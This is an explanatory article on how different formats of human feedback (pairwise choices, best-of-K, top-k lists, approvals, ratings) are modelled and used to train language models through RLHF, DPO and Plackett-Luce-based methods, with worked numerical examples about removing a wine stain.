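# Learning from partial human feedback: how top-k choices, approvals and other formats shape what an AI system learns

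## What kinds of human feedback can train an AI system, and how does the training work?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. It suits tasks such as giving helpful answers, where nobody can write down in advance what makes an output good, but most people can read two outputs and say which they prefer. With enough of these judgements, a developer can build a numerical score to train the system against. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the agent learned from their choices what to aim for. Researchers soon applied the method to text, and it became a standard part of building language models after the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained this way.

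Annotators are the people who judge an AI system's responses, though an AI model now often does this instead. The feedback format is the kind of answer an annotator may give. Annotators can choose between two responses, pick the best of several, list their top few, mark each one acceptable or not, or give each a number. Most large training pipelines rely mainly on choices between two responses, according to the survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026). This design decision limits what the trained system can learn about people's preferences.

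### The training pipeline

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "How do I get red wine out of a white cotton shirt?", and the model can produce four responses:

- A: Blot the stain, rinse it in cold water, then work in dish soap and hydrogen peroxide. Keep the shirt out of the dryer until the stain has gone.
- B: Soak it overnight in oxygen bleach, then wash.
- C: Pour white wine over it.
- D: Wash it hot and tumble-dry it.

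A is thorough, B is correct but terse, C is a folk remedy that does little, and D will probably set the stain for good.

Training starts from a language model that has only learned to continue text. Developers first fine-tune it on example answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing with more questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that this stage used about 13,000 prompts with human-written demonstrations for InstructGPT, the OpenAI models that set the pattern for later work. The model can be described as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses. For a prompt $x$, it gives each response $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. Before any training on preferences, developers save a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, called the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

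Next they sample several responses to each prompt and ask annotators to judge them. OpenAI screened the roughly 40 contractors it hired for InstructGPT, but any two of them agreed on a comparison only about 73% of the time. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, advises collecting judgements on the outputs of the model in training or a close relative, because models differ in how they write. For its Llama 2 chat models, Meta gathered judgements in weekly batches, using the newest version of the model each time, because a reward model quickly loses accuracy on kinds of output it has never seen.

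That reward model is the stand-in for the annotators. Nobody can ask a person about every response the policy tries during training, so developers train a second model to predict what the person would have said. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, the score $r(x, y)$. To fit the scores to people's choices, developers need an assumption about how the two relate, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

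$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_1)}}{e^{r(x, y_1)} + e^{r(x, y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ on prompt $x$. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If responses A, B, C and D have scores of 2, 1.5, 0 and −1, the formula predicts that annotators will choose A over B 62% of the time and A over D 95% of the time.

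The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to all four scores changes nothing, and a score of zero doesn't mark the line between good and bad. This causes problems when the feedback is a thumbs-up. Researchers sometimes multiply the difference by a number $s$, the sharpness of people's choices, which the formula above sets to 1. At $s = 3$ the 62% becomes 82%, and as $s$ approaches zero every choice gets closer to a coin flip.

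Training the reward model then means adjusting it until the choices people actually made look probable. If $y_w$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected, the loss on that comparison is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the annotator picks B over C while the model scores the two equally. The loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69, and the update raises B's score and lowers C's. The update is larger when the model had the order badly wrong. Under Bradley-Terry, an even split among annotators over two responses implies that the responses have equal scores, because the formula cannot represent annotators who want different things.

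With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy to produce high-scoring responses, subject to a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those responses. It is zero when the two policies match and grows as they separate. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily this separation is penalised. InstructGPT's developers optimised this objective with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that repeatedly samples responses, scores them and shifts probability towards those that scored well. They used 31,000 prompts and no human labels for this stage.

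The penalty is needed because the reward model imitates the annotators and is reliable only on text like the text they judged. Without the penalty, the policy will drift towards responses that score well for bad reasons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that the penalty also preserves variety, since the policy can otherwise collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

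The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose A to D are the only possible responses, and the reference policy produces them 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time. With the scores above and $\beta = 1$, the trained policy produces A 35% of the time and B 43%. B stays ahead despite its lower score because the reference policy produces it twice as often as A. At $\beta = 0.5$, A leads with 56%, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it reaches about 99%. The same judgements can therefore favour different responses depending on $\beta$, which annotators never see.

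### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that this solution also works backwards. If every reward function has a matching best policy, then every policy has a matching reward function. Write $\rho(y)$ for the ratio $\pi^*(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the factor by which the best policy raises or lowers the probability of response $y$. Solving the equation for $r$ then gives:

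$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \rho(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can apply to the policy itself, which Rafailov and colleagues called direct preference optimization, or DPO:

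$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)} \Big[ \log \sigma\big( \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_l) \big) \Big]$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over the dataset of comparisons, each with a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The policy being trained is $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The ratio $\rho_\theta(y)$ is the probability this policy gives to response $y$ divided by the probability the frozen reference policy gives it, so it measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of that response. The loss falls as the ratio for the chosen response increases relative to the ratio for the rejected one. As before, $\beta$ is the penalty strength.

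At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so both ratios are 1 and the implied chance of preferring B to C is 50%. If training then doubles B's probability and halves C's, the implied chance rises to 80% with $\beta = 1$, but only to 53% with $\beta = 0.1$. When the penalty is weak, the policy must therefore change much more from the reference to fit the same choice.

Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

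DPO needs no reinforcement learning and no fresh samples during training, so it takes less compute. Developers of many well-known models have used it. Its loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, so training can have the side effect of lowering the probability of both, as long as the rejected one's falls further. Lambert notes that some of the lost probability may go to behaviour nobody judged, and that the practical effect remains poorly understood. DPO and its variants perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning in the controlled comparisons Lambert cites.

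### The feedback formats

Both methods, as described so far, take pairs of responses as input, but annotators can report much more than a preference between two responses. Suppose an annotator reads all four responses about the shirt, ranks them A, B, C, D from best to worst, and thinks only A and B are good enough to pass on to a friend. The set of $K$ responses that an annotator sees together is the choice set, so here $K = 4$, and $k$ is the number of responses the annotator reports.

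| Format | What the annotator does | What this annotator reports |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Picks the better of two responses, here B and C | B |
| Best-of-K choice | Picks the single best response in the choice set | A |
| Top-k list | Names the k best in order, here with k = 2 | A, then B |
| Top-k set | Names the k best without ordering them, here with k = 2 | A and B |
| Full ranking | Puts all K responses in order | A, B, C, D |
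| Approval | Marks each response acceptable or not | A yes, B yes, C no, D no |
| Numerical rating | Scores each response, here from 1 to 5 | A 5, B 4, C 2, D 1 |

The first five formats are comparative and closely related. A pairwise choice is a best-of-K choice with $K = 2$, and a best-of-K choice is a top-k list with $k = 1$. A top-k list that names all but one response is a full ranking, because the remaining response must come last.

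Approval and rating work differently because an annotator can give them to a single response. In this choice set, the approved responses happen to be the top two. If the same annotator saw only C and D, they would have to pick C as the better one, but they would approve neither. Approval depends on the annotator's threshold, which is how good a response must be before that person accepts it. A stricter annotator with the same ranking might approve only A.

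All of these formats have been used in practice. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), annotators read a book excerpt with four possible continuations and selected the best, which is a best-of-K choice. Image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures at once and record which one the user selects. Chat products often put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, which collect approval feedback from ordinary users rather than recruited annotators.

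In one common interface, annotators see two responses and mark a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". This records a pairwise choice and its strength. It isn't a rating, even though the result is a number, because the number compares the two responses. Anthropic used an eight-point scale of this kind in its early work on Claude, then reduced each answer to a choice of A or B before training the reward model. For Llama 2, Meta tried to keep some of the strength information by training the reward model to score the two responses further apart when the preference was stronger. It dropped this method for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns.

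### Why the choice between two became the default

Part of the reason is that ratings are hard to give consistently. A rating depends on an unstated baseline, so someone who has just read fifty bad answers about laundry may well give B a 5. In a comparison, the baseline is the other response, which the annotator can see. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, conclude that comparisons are generally easier to give than ratings and less prone to bias and inconsistency. They also point out that each comparison carries little information. As a result, a reward model can attribute the annotator's choice to the wrong feature of a response.

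Rankings also give annotators a visible baseline, and they carry more information than binary comparisons, so ease of judgement can't fully explain why developers use binary comparisons. Ordering nine responses is hard work, and longer lists take more effort. *Llama 2* (2023) used binary comparisons mainly to cover the widest range of prompts, and collected over a million of them. An annotator who reads two responses per prompt gets through more prompts in a day than one who reads nine.

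Kaufmann and colleagues, however, also report an argument for larger choice sets, from the 2019 work with book excerpts. An annotator has to understand the prompt before judging any responses, and a larger set spreads that reading time over more of them. Whether a larger set is better probably depends on the length of the prompt. A question about a wine stain takes almost no time to read, so two responses are enough. Asking for a single choice after someone has read a long document seems wasteful. Kaufmann and colleagues also cite some direct evidence for rankings, a 2021 study by Askell and colleagues that tried both formats and found that ranking performed better.

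Feedback collected in a richer format can still be converted to pairs for training, as it was for InstructGPT. To speed up collection, OpenAI asked annotators to rank four to nine responses at a time. It then trained the reward model on the pairwise comparisons that each ranking implies. A ranking of $K$ responses implies $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so nine responses give 36, and the order A, B, C, D gives six: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D.

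Those pairs are not independent evidence, since they all come from one person's ranking. When OpenAI's researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, because each response could appear in $K - 1$ separate updates. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and dividing the loss by the number of pairs, so that a nine-response ranking counts as one item rather than 36. This also saved computation, as the model had to score each response only once. The annotators had also supplied ratings from 1 to 7 and yes-or-no labels for matters such as invented facts and harmful advice, but the reward model's loss used only the comparisons. Developers can also train on a whole ranking with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to ordered lists. Lambert describes the DPO version of that approach as far less used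 in practice.

Preference training still mostly uses pairwise comparisons, which habit and existing tools now keep as the default. The full training recipe has grown much longer since 2022. Lambert describes preference training as one part of a sequence that also includes fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and says leading models go through many rounds. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* lists only a couple of public datasets that preserve whole rankings. Outsiders can't see how the leading companies collect their own data or how they balance human against AI judgements, so any account of current practice relies on what open projects publish.

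Collecting only pairwise choices may lose little information when the goal is to learn which of two responses people prefer. The same survey analysed HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators gave choices, scores and written comments, and measured how much each helped to recover the annotators' aggregated preference. The choices captured most of the information, and the scores and comments added only modestly. But the target was itself a preference between two responses, which a pairwise choice records directly. The survey similarly notes that how informative a format is depends on the goal.

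Many of today's public preference datasets go through a conversion much like InstructGPT's, but they start with ratings from an AI model. In UltraFeedback, one of the most widely used, a model scores several responses to each prompt. Developers then pair the top-scoring response with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one. In the shirt example, ratings of 5, 4, 2 and 1 might become "A over D", which leaves out the fact that B was nearly as good as A.

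## How much of a person's ranking does each format record?

The annotator ranks the four responses about the shirt in the order A, B, C, D. Assume for now that this ranking never changes and the annotator never misclicks. Before seeing any answer, a developer has 24 possible rankings to consider (4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and every answer rules some of them out. *Efficient Probabilistic Inference with Partial Ranking Queries* (Huang, Kapoor and Guestrin, 2012) treats an incomplete answer as the set of full rankings that fit it. The number of rankings in that set is a simple measure of how much a format records.

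Four options, A, B, C and D, can be ranked in 24 ways. If the annotator picks B over C, 12 of those rankings remain possible. If they pick A as the best of the four, six remain, because the other three can follow in any order. If they report A and B as the top two without ordering them, four remain, because the top pair and the bottom pair can each go in either order. If they name A first and B second, two remain, because only the order of C and D is unknown.

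| Format | Answer | Rankings still possible | Bits | Pairs decided, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | B over C | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Best-of-4 choice | A | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Top-2 set | A and B | 4 | 2.58 | 4 |
| Top-2 list | A, then B | 2 | 3.58 | 5 |
| Full ranking | A, B, C, D | 1 | 4.58 | 6 |

Each bit halves the number of possible rankings, so the number of bits is $\log_2(24/\text{rankings left})$. The last column rises faster than the bits because the order of some pairs follows from the order of others. If a developer already knows that A beats B and B beats C, learning that A beats C adds no information.

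*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) points out that a noise-free comparison provides at most one bit. Recovering the 4.58 bits in a ranking of four items can therefore take five comparisons, and five are enough if the developer chooses each one based on the earlier answers. If the developer instead picks five of the six pairs at random, there is a 50% chance that the missing pair is one of the three that are adjacent in the ranking (A and B, B and C, or C and D), whose order can't be worked out from the other five answers.

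The table makes larger choice sets look better than they are because it doesn't account for how many responses a person has to read. A pairwise choice and a best-of-4 choice both yield half a bit per response read: one bit for two responses and two bits for four. A best-of-9 choice yields less per response, at 3.17 bits for nine. Ranking all four responses yields more than twice as much per response as a pairwise or best-of-4 choice. So, apart from the time saved by reading the prompt only once, most of the gain from a large choice set comes from asking people to rank more of the responses.

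Measuring feedback in bits also gives every part of the ranking equal weight. Suppose the annotator makes two separate comparisons, preferring A to B and C to D. Like a best-of-4 choice, these provide two bits and leave six possible rankings, but A comes first in three of them and C in the other three. A developer who mainly wants the policy to produce the best response would much rather have the best-of-4 choice.

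The counts also hold only if all 24 rankings were equally likely beforehand. Rankings with D near the top were less likely, because D ruins the shirt. If a developer is already 95% sure that an annotator will put A above D, asking about that pair gives about 0.29 bits of information on average.

### What approvals add

Now suppose the annotator marks each response acceptable or not, and approves A and B. If annotators never approve a response while rejecting one they prefer, this leaves the same four rankings as the top-2 set. Huang and colleagues accordingly put approval ballots in the same class as other two-group answers. But the approvals also show that this person's threshold lies between B and C. A full ranking can't show that, since somebody who ranks the responses A, B, C, D might find all of them acceptable, or none.

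*Choosing by means of approval-preferential voting. The path-revised approval choice* (2014) combines rankings and approvals by adding the status quo to the ranking as an extra item, since approving an option amounts to preferring it to the status quo. The annotator's full position is then A, B, status quo, C, D. Five items have 120 possible orders, which is the 24 rankings times the five places where the threshold could fall. Approving exactly A and B leaves four of these orders possible, while a full ranking without approvals leaves five.

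How much approvals reveal about a ranking depends on where the annotator's threshold falls. Approving only A leaves six possible rankings. Approving everything except D also leaves six, but it tells the developer which response is worst instead of which is best. If the annotator approves all four responses, or none, all 24 rankings remain possible. Averaged over the five possible thresholds with equal weight, approving or not approving each of the four responses gives about 1.3 bits of information about the ranking, less than the two bits from picking the best response.

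A ballot that approves every candidate or none has no effect on an election's outcome, as *Voting, the symmetric group, and representation theory* (2007) notes. Training is different because the policy can produce responses other than the four on the screen. If the annotator rejects all four, the developer learns that the policy should produce a different answer or "I don't know."

A forced top-k set can't convey this. If the same annotator has to pick the best three responses about the shirt, they must include C, the white wine, which they would never pass on to a friend. With $k = 1$, they must leave out B, although it is perfectly good. The developer chose $k$ before anyone saw the responses, so the boundary between reported and unreported responses has no fixed relation to quality. When every response to a hard prompt is bad, the annotator still has to select $k$ of them. Best-of-K choices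 have the same problem, which developers could reduce by adding a "none of these" button.

A developer can recover an annotator's whole ranking from enough pairwise choices, but asking the same person for approvals again doesn't help. If an annotator with a fixed threshold and no noise approves both responses A and B, they will do so every time, so their approvals will never show which one they prefer.

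Approvals from other people can show which of two items is better, even when one person gives both the same mark, if people's thresholds differ. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) works out how many people this takes when everyone agrees on the order and differs only in strictness. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, thresholds are spread evenly over that range, and A has quality 0.90 and B has 0.85. Only the one person in 20 whose threshold falls between those values will approve A and reject B. Everyone else gives A and B the same mark, though any one of them could have said which was better.

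Villemaud and colleagues prove that learning a near-perfect ranking of $n$ responses from approvals takes a number of people that grows like $n^2$, so doubling the responses roughly quadruples the people. For a perfect ranking, the expected number of people is infinite, because two responses can be so close in quality that almost nobody's threshold falls between them. Sorting by comparisons takes a number of questions that grows only like $n \log n$. Villemaud and colleagues conclude that comparisons are better for fine-grained rankings. That seems right, but their measure doesn't count information about which responses people find acceptable, which is the main reason to collect approvals.

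### Feedback as a choice among options

Real annotators are inconsistent, and a reward model needs a formula that links their answers to scores. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one that covers many kinds of feedback. They focused on robots, which can learn from someone pushing them aside or switching them off as well as from explicit answers. They treat any such act as a choice from a set of options, with a grounding that maps each option to the behaviour it stands for. When someone hits a robot's off switch, the options are pressing and not pressing. Pressing stands for the robot staying where it is, and not pressing for the robot carrying on.

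The person then tends to choose the option whose behaviour has the higher reward:

$$P(o \mid r, \mathcal{O}) = \frac{e^{s R(o)}}{\sum_{o' \in \mathcal{O}} e^{s R(o')}}, \qquad R(o) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \psi(o)}\big[r(x, y)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of options, $o$ is the one the person chose, and $\psi(o)$ is its grounding, which may be a single response or a distribution over several. $R(o)$ is the average reward of that grounding, and $s$ is the sharpness of the person's choices. Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by showing that it assumes the least about the person beyond their falling short of the best option by a set amount on average.

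Three of the feedback formats fit as follows.

| Format | Options | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | B, C | Each option stands for itself |
| Best-of-4 choice | A, B, C, D | Each option stands for itself |
| Approval of B | Yes, no | "Yes" stands for B, "no" for the response the person expected |

With two options, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. In the best-of-4 choice, with the scores from the first section (2, 1.5, 0 and −1) and $s = 1$, the annotator picks A 56% of the time, B 34%, C 8% and D 3%. As $s$ grows, A's chance approaches 100% and each answer becomes a hard constraint on the scores, so the counting argument applies again.

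The approval row adapts what Jeon and colleagues say about reward and punishment. They cite studies in which people rewarded or punished an agent according to how well it did relative to their expectations. On that reading, a thumbs-down means "worse than I expected", rather than a score of −1 as a developer might assume, and the expected response acts as the approval threshold. If the annotator expects a response worth 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of approval, B 62%, C 27% and D 12%. If they have got used to excellent answers and expect a 2, B's chance drops to 38%.

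This approach is fragile for approvals because one of the options exists only in the annotator's head, whereas the developer knows both options in a pairwise choice. Jeon and colleagues warn that guessing wrongly about unseen options can lead to worse conclusions about the reward. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) similarly notes that a thumbs-up can mean different things depending on who gives it. A comparison avoids that ambiguity, but its usefulness depends heavily on which responses the developer pairs.

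Researchers who adopt the framework don't always use it for every format. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback for game-like control tasks. They modelled comparisons as choices, but treated each rating as a direct measurement of reward and trained the predicted reward to match it.

The framework also separates what one answer reveals from what unlimited answers could reveal. A demonstration, in which someone writes the ideal answer, is a choice from everything they could have written, so it implies many comparisons at once. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that, in a small simulated environment, five demonstrations narrowed down the reward function more than five comparisons did. With unlimited answers, the order reversed and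 comparisons left the least ambiguity. Demonstrations show only what is best, whereas a developer can ask for a comparison between any two behaviours, including two bad ones.

### What no comparison can detect

Even unlimited comparisons usually don't determine a reward function uniquely, which statisticians describe by saying that it isn't identifiable. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) catalogued the changes to a reward function that would not affect different kinds of data. They then examined which of those changes would alter the trained policy, since the others are harmless.

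The simplest case is the added constant from the first section. Comparisons within a prompt can't reveal it, even if it differs from one prompt to the next. Rafailov and colleagues prove that such shifts don't affect the best policy either. In the formula for that policy, adding $c$ to every score multiplies every term by $e^{c/\beta}$, and dividing by $Z(x)$ cancels that factor.

The constant does matter when somebody uses the scores for another purpose. A developer might want the chatbot to stay silent whenever its best response scores below 1, but if the reward model was trained only on comparisons, a score of 1 can mean different things on different prompts. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier work shifted the scores to average zero on each prompt. A prompt with only terrible responses then gets the same average as a prompt with only good ones, so setting a meaningful zero still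 requires something like an approval.

The scale of the scores matters more, because the policy depends on it. An annotator with sharpness 1 who sees a gap of 0.5 between A and B will choose A 62% of the time, and so will an annotator with sharpness 0.5 who sees a gap of 1. Comparisons can determine only the product of sharpness and gap, so developers usually fix the scale by setting $s = 1$. Doubling all the scores has the same effect on the policy as halving the penalty $\beta$, and in the shirt example halving $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 moved the lead from B to A. A developer can compensate for the scale by tuning $\beta$, but can't determine the right value from the annotators' answers.

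Noise-free comparisons reveal only the order of the scores, which leaves much more undetermined. If A's score rises from 2 to 6 and the other scores stay the same, a perfectly consistent annotator will give exactly the same answers. Yet with $\beta = 1$ and the same reference policy, the trained policy will produce A 97% of the time instead of 35%.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that noisy comparisons can be more informative than perfect ones. If people make more mistakes on close pairs, their error rate on a pair shows how close the two options are. Approvals work the same way. A noisy annotator who approves A 73% of the time and B 62% of the time reveals that they rank A above B, which a consistent annotator would hide.

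This benefit depends on the errors following the assumed formula, as Skalse and colleagues stress. Someone who misclicks on one comparison in ten will choose the better response 90% of the time, however close the two responses are, so those rates carry no information about the size of the gap in quality. Measuring the rates precisely would also require asking the same person about the same pair many times. A reward model instead has to pool answers from different people and about similar pairs, so disagreement between annotators can look like a small gap in quality. The order of the learned scores is therefore more trustworthy than the gaps between them.

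Order alone is enough if the policy will always give the single best response and the outcome is certain, but not when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an AI agent can either get B's result for sure or take a gamble with equal chances of A's result and D's. With the original scores, the gamble averages 0.5, well below B's 1.5. If A's score is 6 instead, the gamble averages 2.5 and becomes the better option. Both sets of scores imply the same ranking, so a ranking of the four outcomes can't determine whether the agent should gamble. Asking people to compare gambles would help, because those preferences determine the scores up to an added constant and a change of scale.

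Tasks with many steps add further ambiguities. If annotators compare only complete attempts from the same starting point, a reward function can add credit at one step and remove it at a later one without changing any comparison. This is harmless for training the best policy in the same environment. Comparisons also can't constrain the reward for situations the agent could never have reached, which becomes a problem if a developer reuses the reward function where those situations occur.

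Skalse and colleagues found that comparisons between short fragments of behaviour remove nearly all of this ambiguity, provided the noise follows their formula with a known sharpness. This is partly because a fragment can be empty. An empty fragment has zero reward, so comparing another fragment with it shows whether that fragment is better than nothing, much as an approval compares a response with the status quo. They also prove that when two kinds of data each reveal something the other doesn't, combining them leaves less ambiguity than using either alone. This applies to rankings and approvals. For the shirt, the full ranking leaves five of the 120 possible positions and the approvals leave four, but only one position fits both.

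## How is a system trained on a best choice or a top-k list?

Training on a best-of-K choice or a top-k list works much like training on pairs, but uses a different formula for the probability of each answer. The usual formula is the Plackett-Luce model, which builds a ranking from successive best choices.

### From one best choice to a list

In this example, the four responses about the shirt have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. B's score is a little lower than in the earlier examples, so that the gaps are equal. The choice formula from the previous section, with $s = 1$, gives each response a weight of $e$ raised to its score. A response's chance of first place is its share of the total weight. A's weight is 7.39 out of a total of 11.48, so its chance is 64%. For second place, the model removes the winner and applies the same rule to the remaining responses.

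| Response | Score | Weight | Chance of first place | Chance of second place if A came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.39 | 64% | – |
| B | 1 | 2.72 | 24% | 67% |
| C | 0 | 1.00 | 9% | 24% |
| D | −1 | 0.37 | 3% | 9% |

The list "A then B" therefore has a probability of 0.64 × 0.67, or 0.43. To write this in general, number the responses so that $y_1, \dots, y_k$ is the annotator's list, best first, and $y_{k+1}, \dots, y_K$ are the unreported responses in any order:

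$$P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_k \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{e^{r(x, y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r(x, y_j)}}$$

With $k = 1$ this is the best-of-K formula, and with $k = 1$ and $K = 2$ it is Bradley-Terry. The unreported responses appear only in the denominators, so the developer doesn't have to guess how the annotator would have ordered C and D. The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, a sum of $k$ terms, one for each reported position.

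The two formats push the scores in different directions. Suppose the reward model already has the scores in the table and an annotator picks A as the best of four. The update raises A's score and lowers the others in proportion to their chances of first place, so B's score falls the most, by nearly three times as much as C's. B is still a good answer, and about a quarter of annotators pick it, which pushes its score back up. If the annotator instead reports "A then B", the second term of the loss raises B's score by more than the first term lowers it, so B's score rises slightly and C's takes most of the decrease.

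Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, describe an equivalent process that helps to explain why the model can reuse one formula at every position. The responses run a race, and the ranking is the order in which they finish. Each response's finishing time is drawn from an exponential distribution with mean $e^{-r}$, so A takes 0.14 on average and D takes 2.72. Exponential times are memoryless, which means that the time a response has already spent running doesn't affect how much longer it will take. If A finishes first, the contest for second place is therefore equivalent to a new race between B, C and D.

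In this race, A finishes ahead of B 73% of the time, however many other responses are running. Bradley-Terry predicts the same rate for a pairwise choice between responses with a score gap of 1. The model assumes that other responses don't change the odds between A and B, a property known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Real annotators can violate this assumption when some of the responses resemble each other.

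### When the annotator doesn't give an order

If an annotator reports A and B as the top two without saying which is better, the developer has to add the probabilities of both orders. "A then B" has a probability of 0.43 and "B then A" has a probability of 0.24 × 0.84, or 0.20, so the set has a probability of 0.63. *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (2020) likewise defines an unordered sample as an ordered sample with the order discarded.

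The number of possible orders grows very quickly. Three responses can be ordered in six ways, five in 120, and ten in about 3.6 million. In a second paper, *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016), Khetan and Oh treat this growth as the main obstacle to learning from unordered groups, since the developer has to recompute the sum for every answer at every step of training.

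For choice sets that a person can read in one sitting, the sum is short enough to compute directly. Longer sums can be replaced by a shorter calculation, which uses the fact that A and B are the top two exactly when each of them finishes ahead of both C and D. The probability of this is 1, minus the chance that C or D beats A (0.16), minus the chance that C or D beats B (0.33), plus the chance that C or D beats both A and B (0.12), which was subtracted twice. This again gives 0.63. The method needs $2^k$ terms for $k$ reported responses, so ten responses take 1,024 terms instead of 3.6 million.

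Leaving out the order of the top items sometimes makes estimates only slightly less accurate. Khetan and Oh simulated 100,000 people who each saw 16 or 32 items out of 512 and reported an unordered top group. When the group was small relative to the choice set, scores estimated from these reports were about as accurate as scores from an estimator that also knew the order inside each group. This fits the earlier way of counting information, since naming the top three of 32 items provides 12.3 bits and ordering them adds only 2.6. The order is probably worth asking for with the small sets common in AI training, because a group of two responses out of four is half of the choice set.

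### Training the policy directly

A developer can train a reward model with the Plackett-Luce loss and then run reinforcement learning as usual. The 2019 work with book excerpts used a loss of this kind to train its reward model on best-of-four choices. The alternative is to skip the reward model, as DPO does for pairs. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) presents a general version of this approach called Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO).

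The derivation reuses the DPO substitution, which replaces the score $r(x, y)$ with $\beta \log \rho_\theta(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$. A response's weight then becomes $\rho_\theta(y)^\beta \, Z(x)^\beta$, and $Z(x)$ cancels as it does for pairs, however many responses there are. This leaves the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \frac{\rho_\theta(y_i)^\beta}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} \rho_\theta(y_j)^\beta}\right]$$

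At the start of training, every ratio $\rho_\theta$ is 1, and the policy's implied probability for "A then B" is 1/4 × 1/3, or 8.3%. Suppose training doubles A's probability, leaves B's unchanged and halves those of C and D. With $\beta = 1$, the implied probability of the list rises to 25%. With the weaker penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, it rises only to 9.5%, the same effect as in DPO.

Longer top-$k$ lists add little computation, because the model has to process all $K$ responses anyway. Tang and Feng found that training time rose roughly in proportion to $K$ and hardly changed with $k$.

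The formula above comes from the multinomial logit model, the economists' name for the rule that gives each option a share of the total weight. RCPO can also use other models of choice. The main requirements are that an answer's probability depends on the prompt and the choice set only through the responses' scores, and that the logarithm of that probability is easy to differentiate. The first requirement rules out some real behaviour, such as that of an annotator who tends to pick whichever response appears first on the screen.

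### A choice model that uses only order

The second model that Tang and Feng tested, Mallows-RMJ, ignores the size of the score gaps. It assumes a central ranking of the responses, and makes a ranking exponentially less likely the further it is from the central one. RMJ stands for the reverse major index, a measure of distance between rankings that happens to give simple formulas. For a best-of-K choice, the probability of picking response $y$ is

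$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\phi^{d(y)}}{1 + \phi + \dots + \phi^{K-1}}$$

where $d(y)$ is the number of responses in the choice set that the central ranking places above $y$. The dispersion $\phi$ lies between 0 and 1. Near 0, annotators almost always pick the top response, and near 1 they pick at random.

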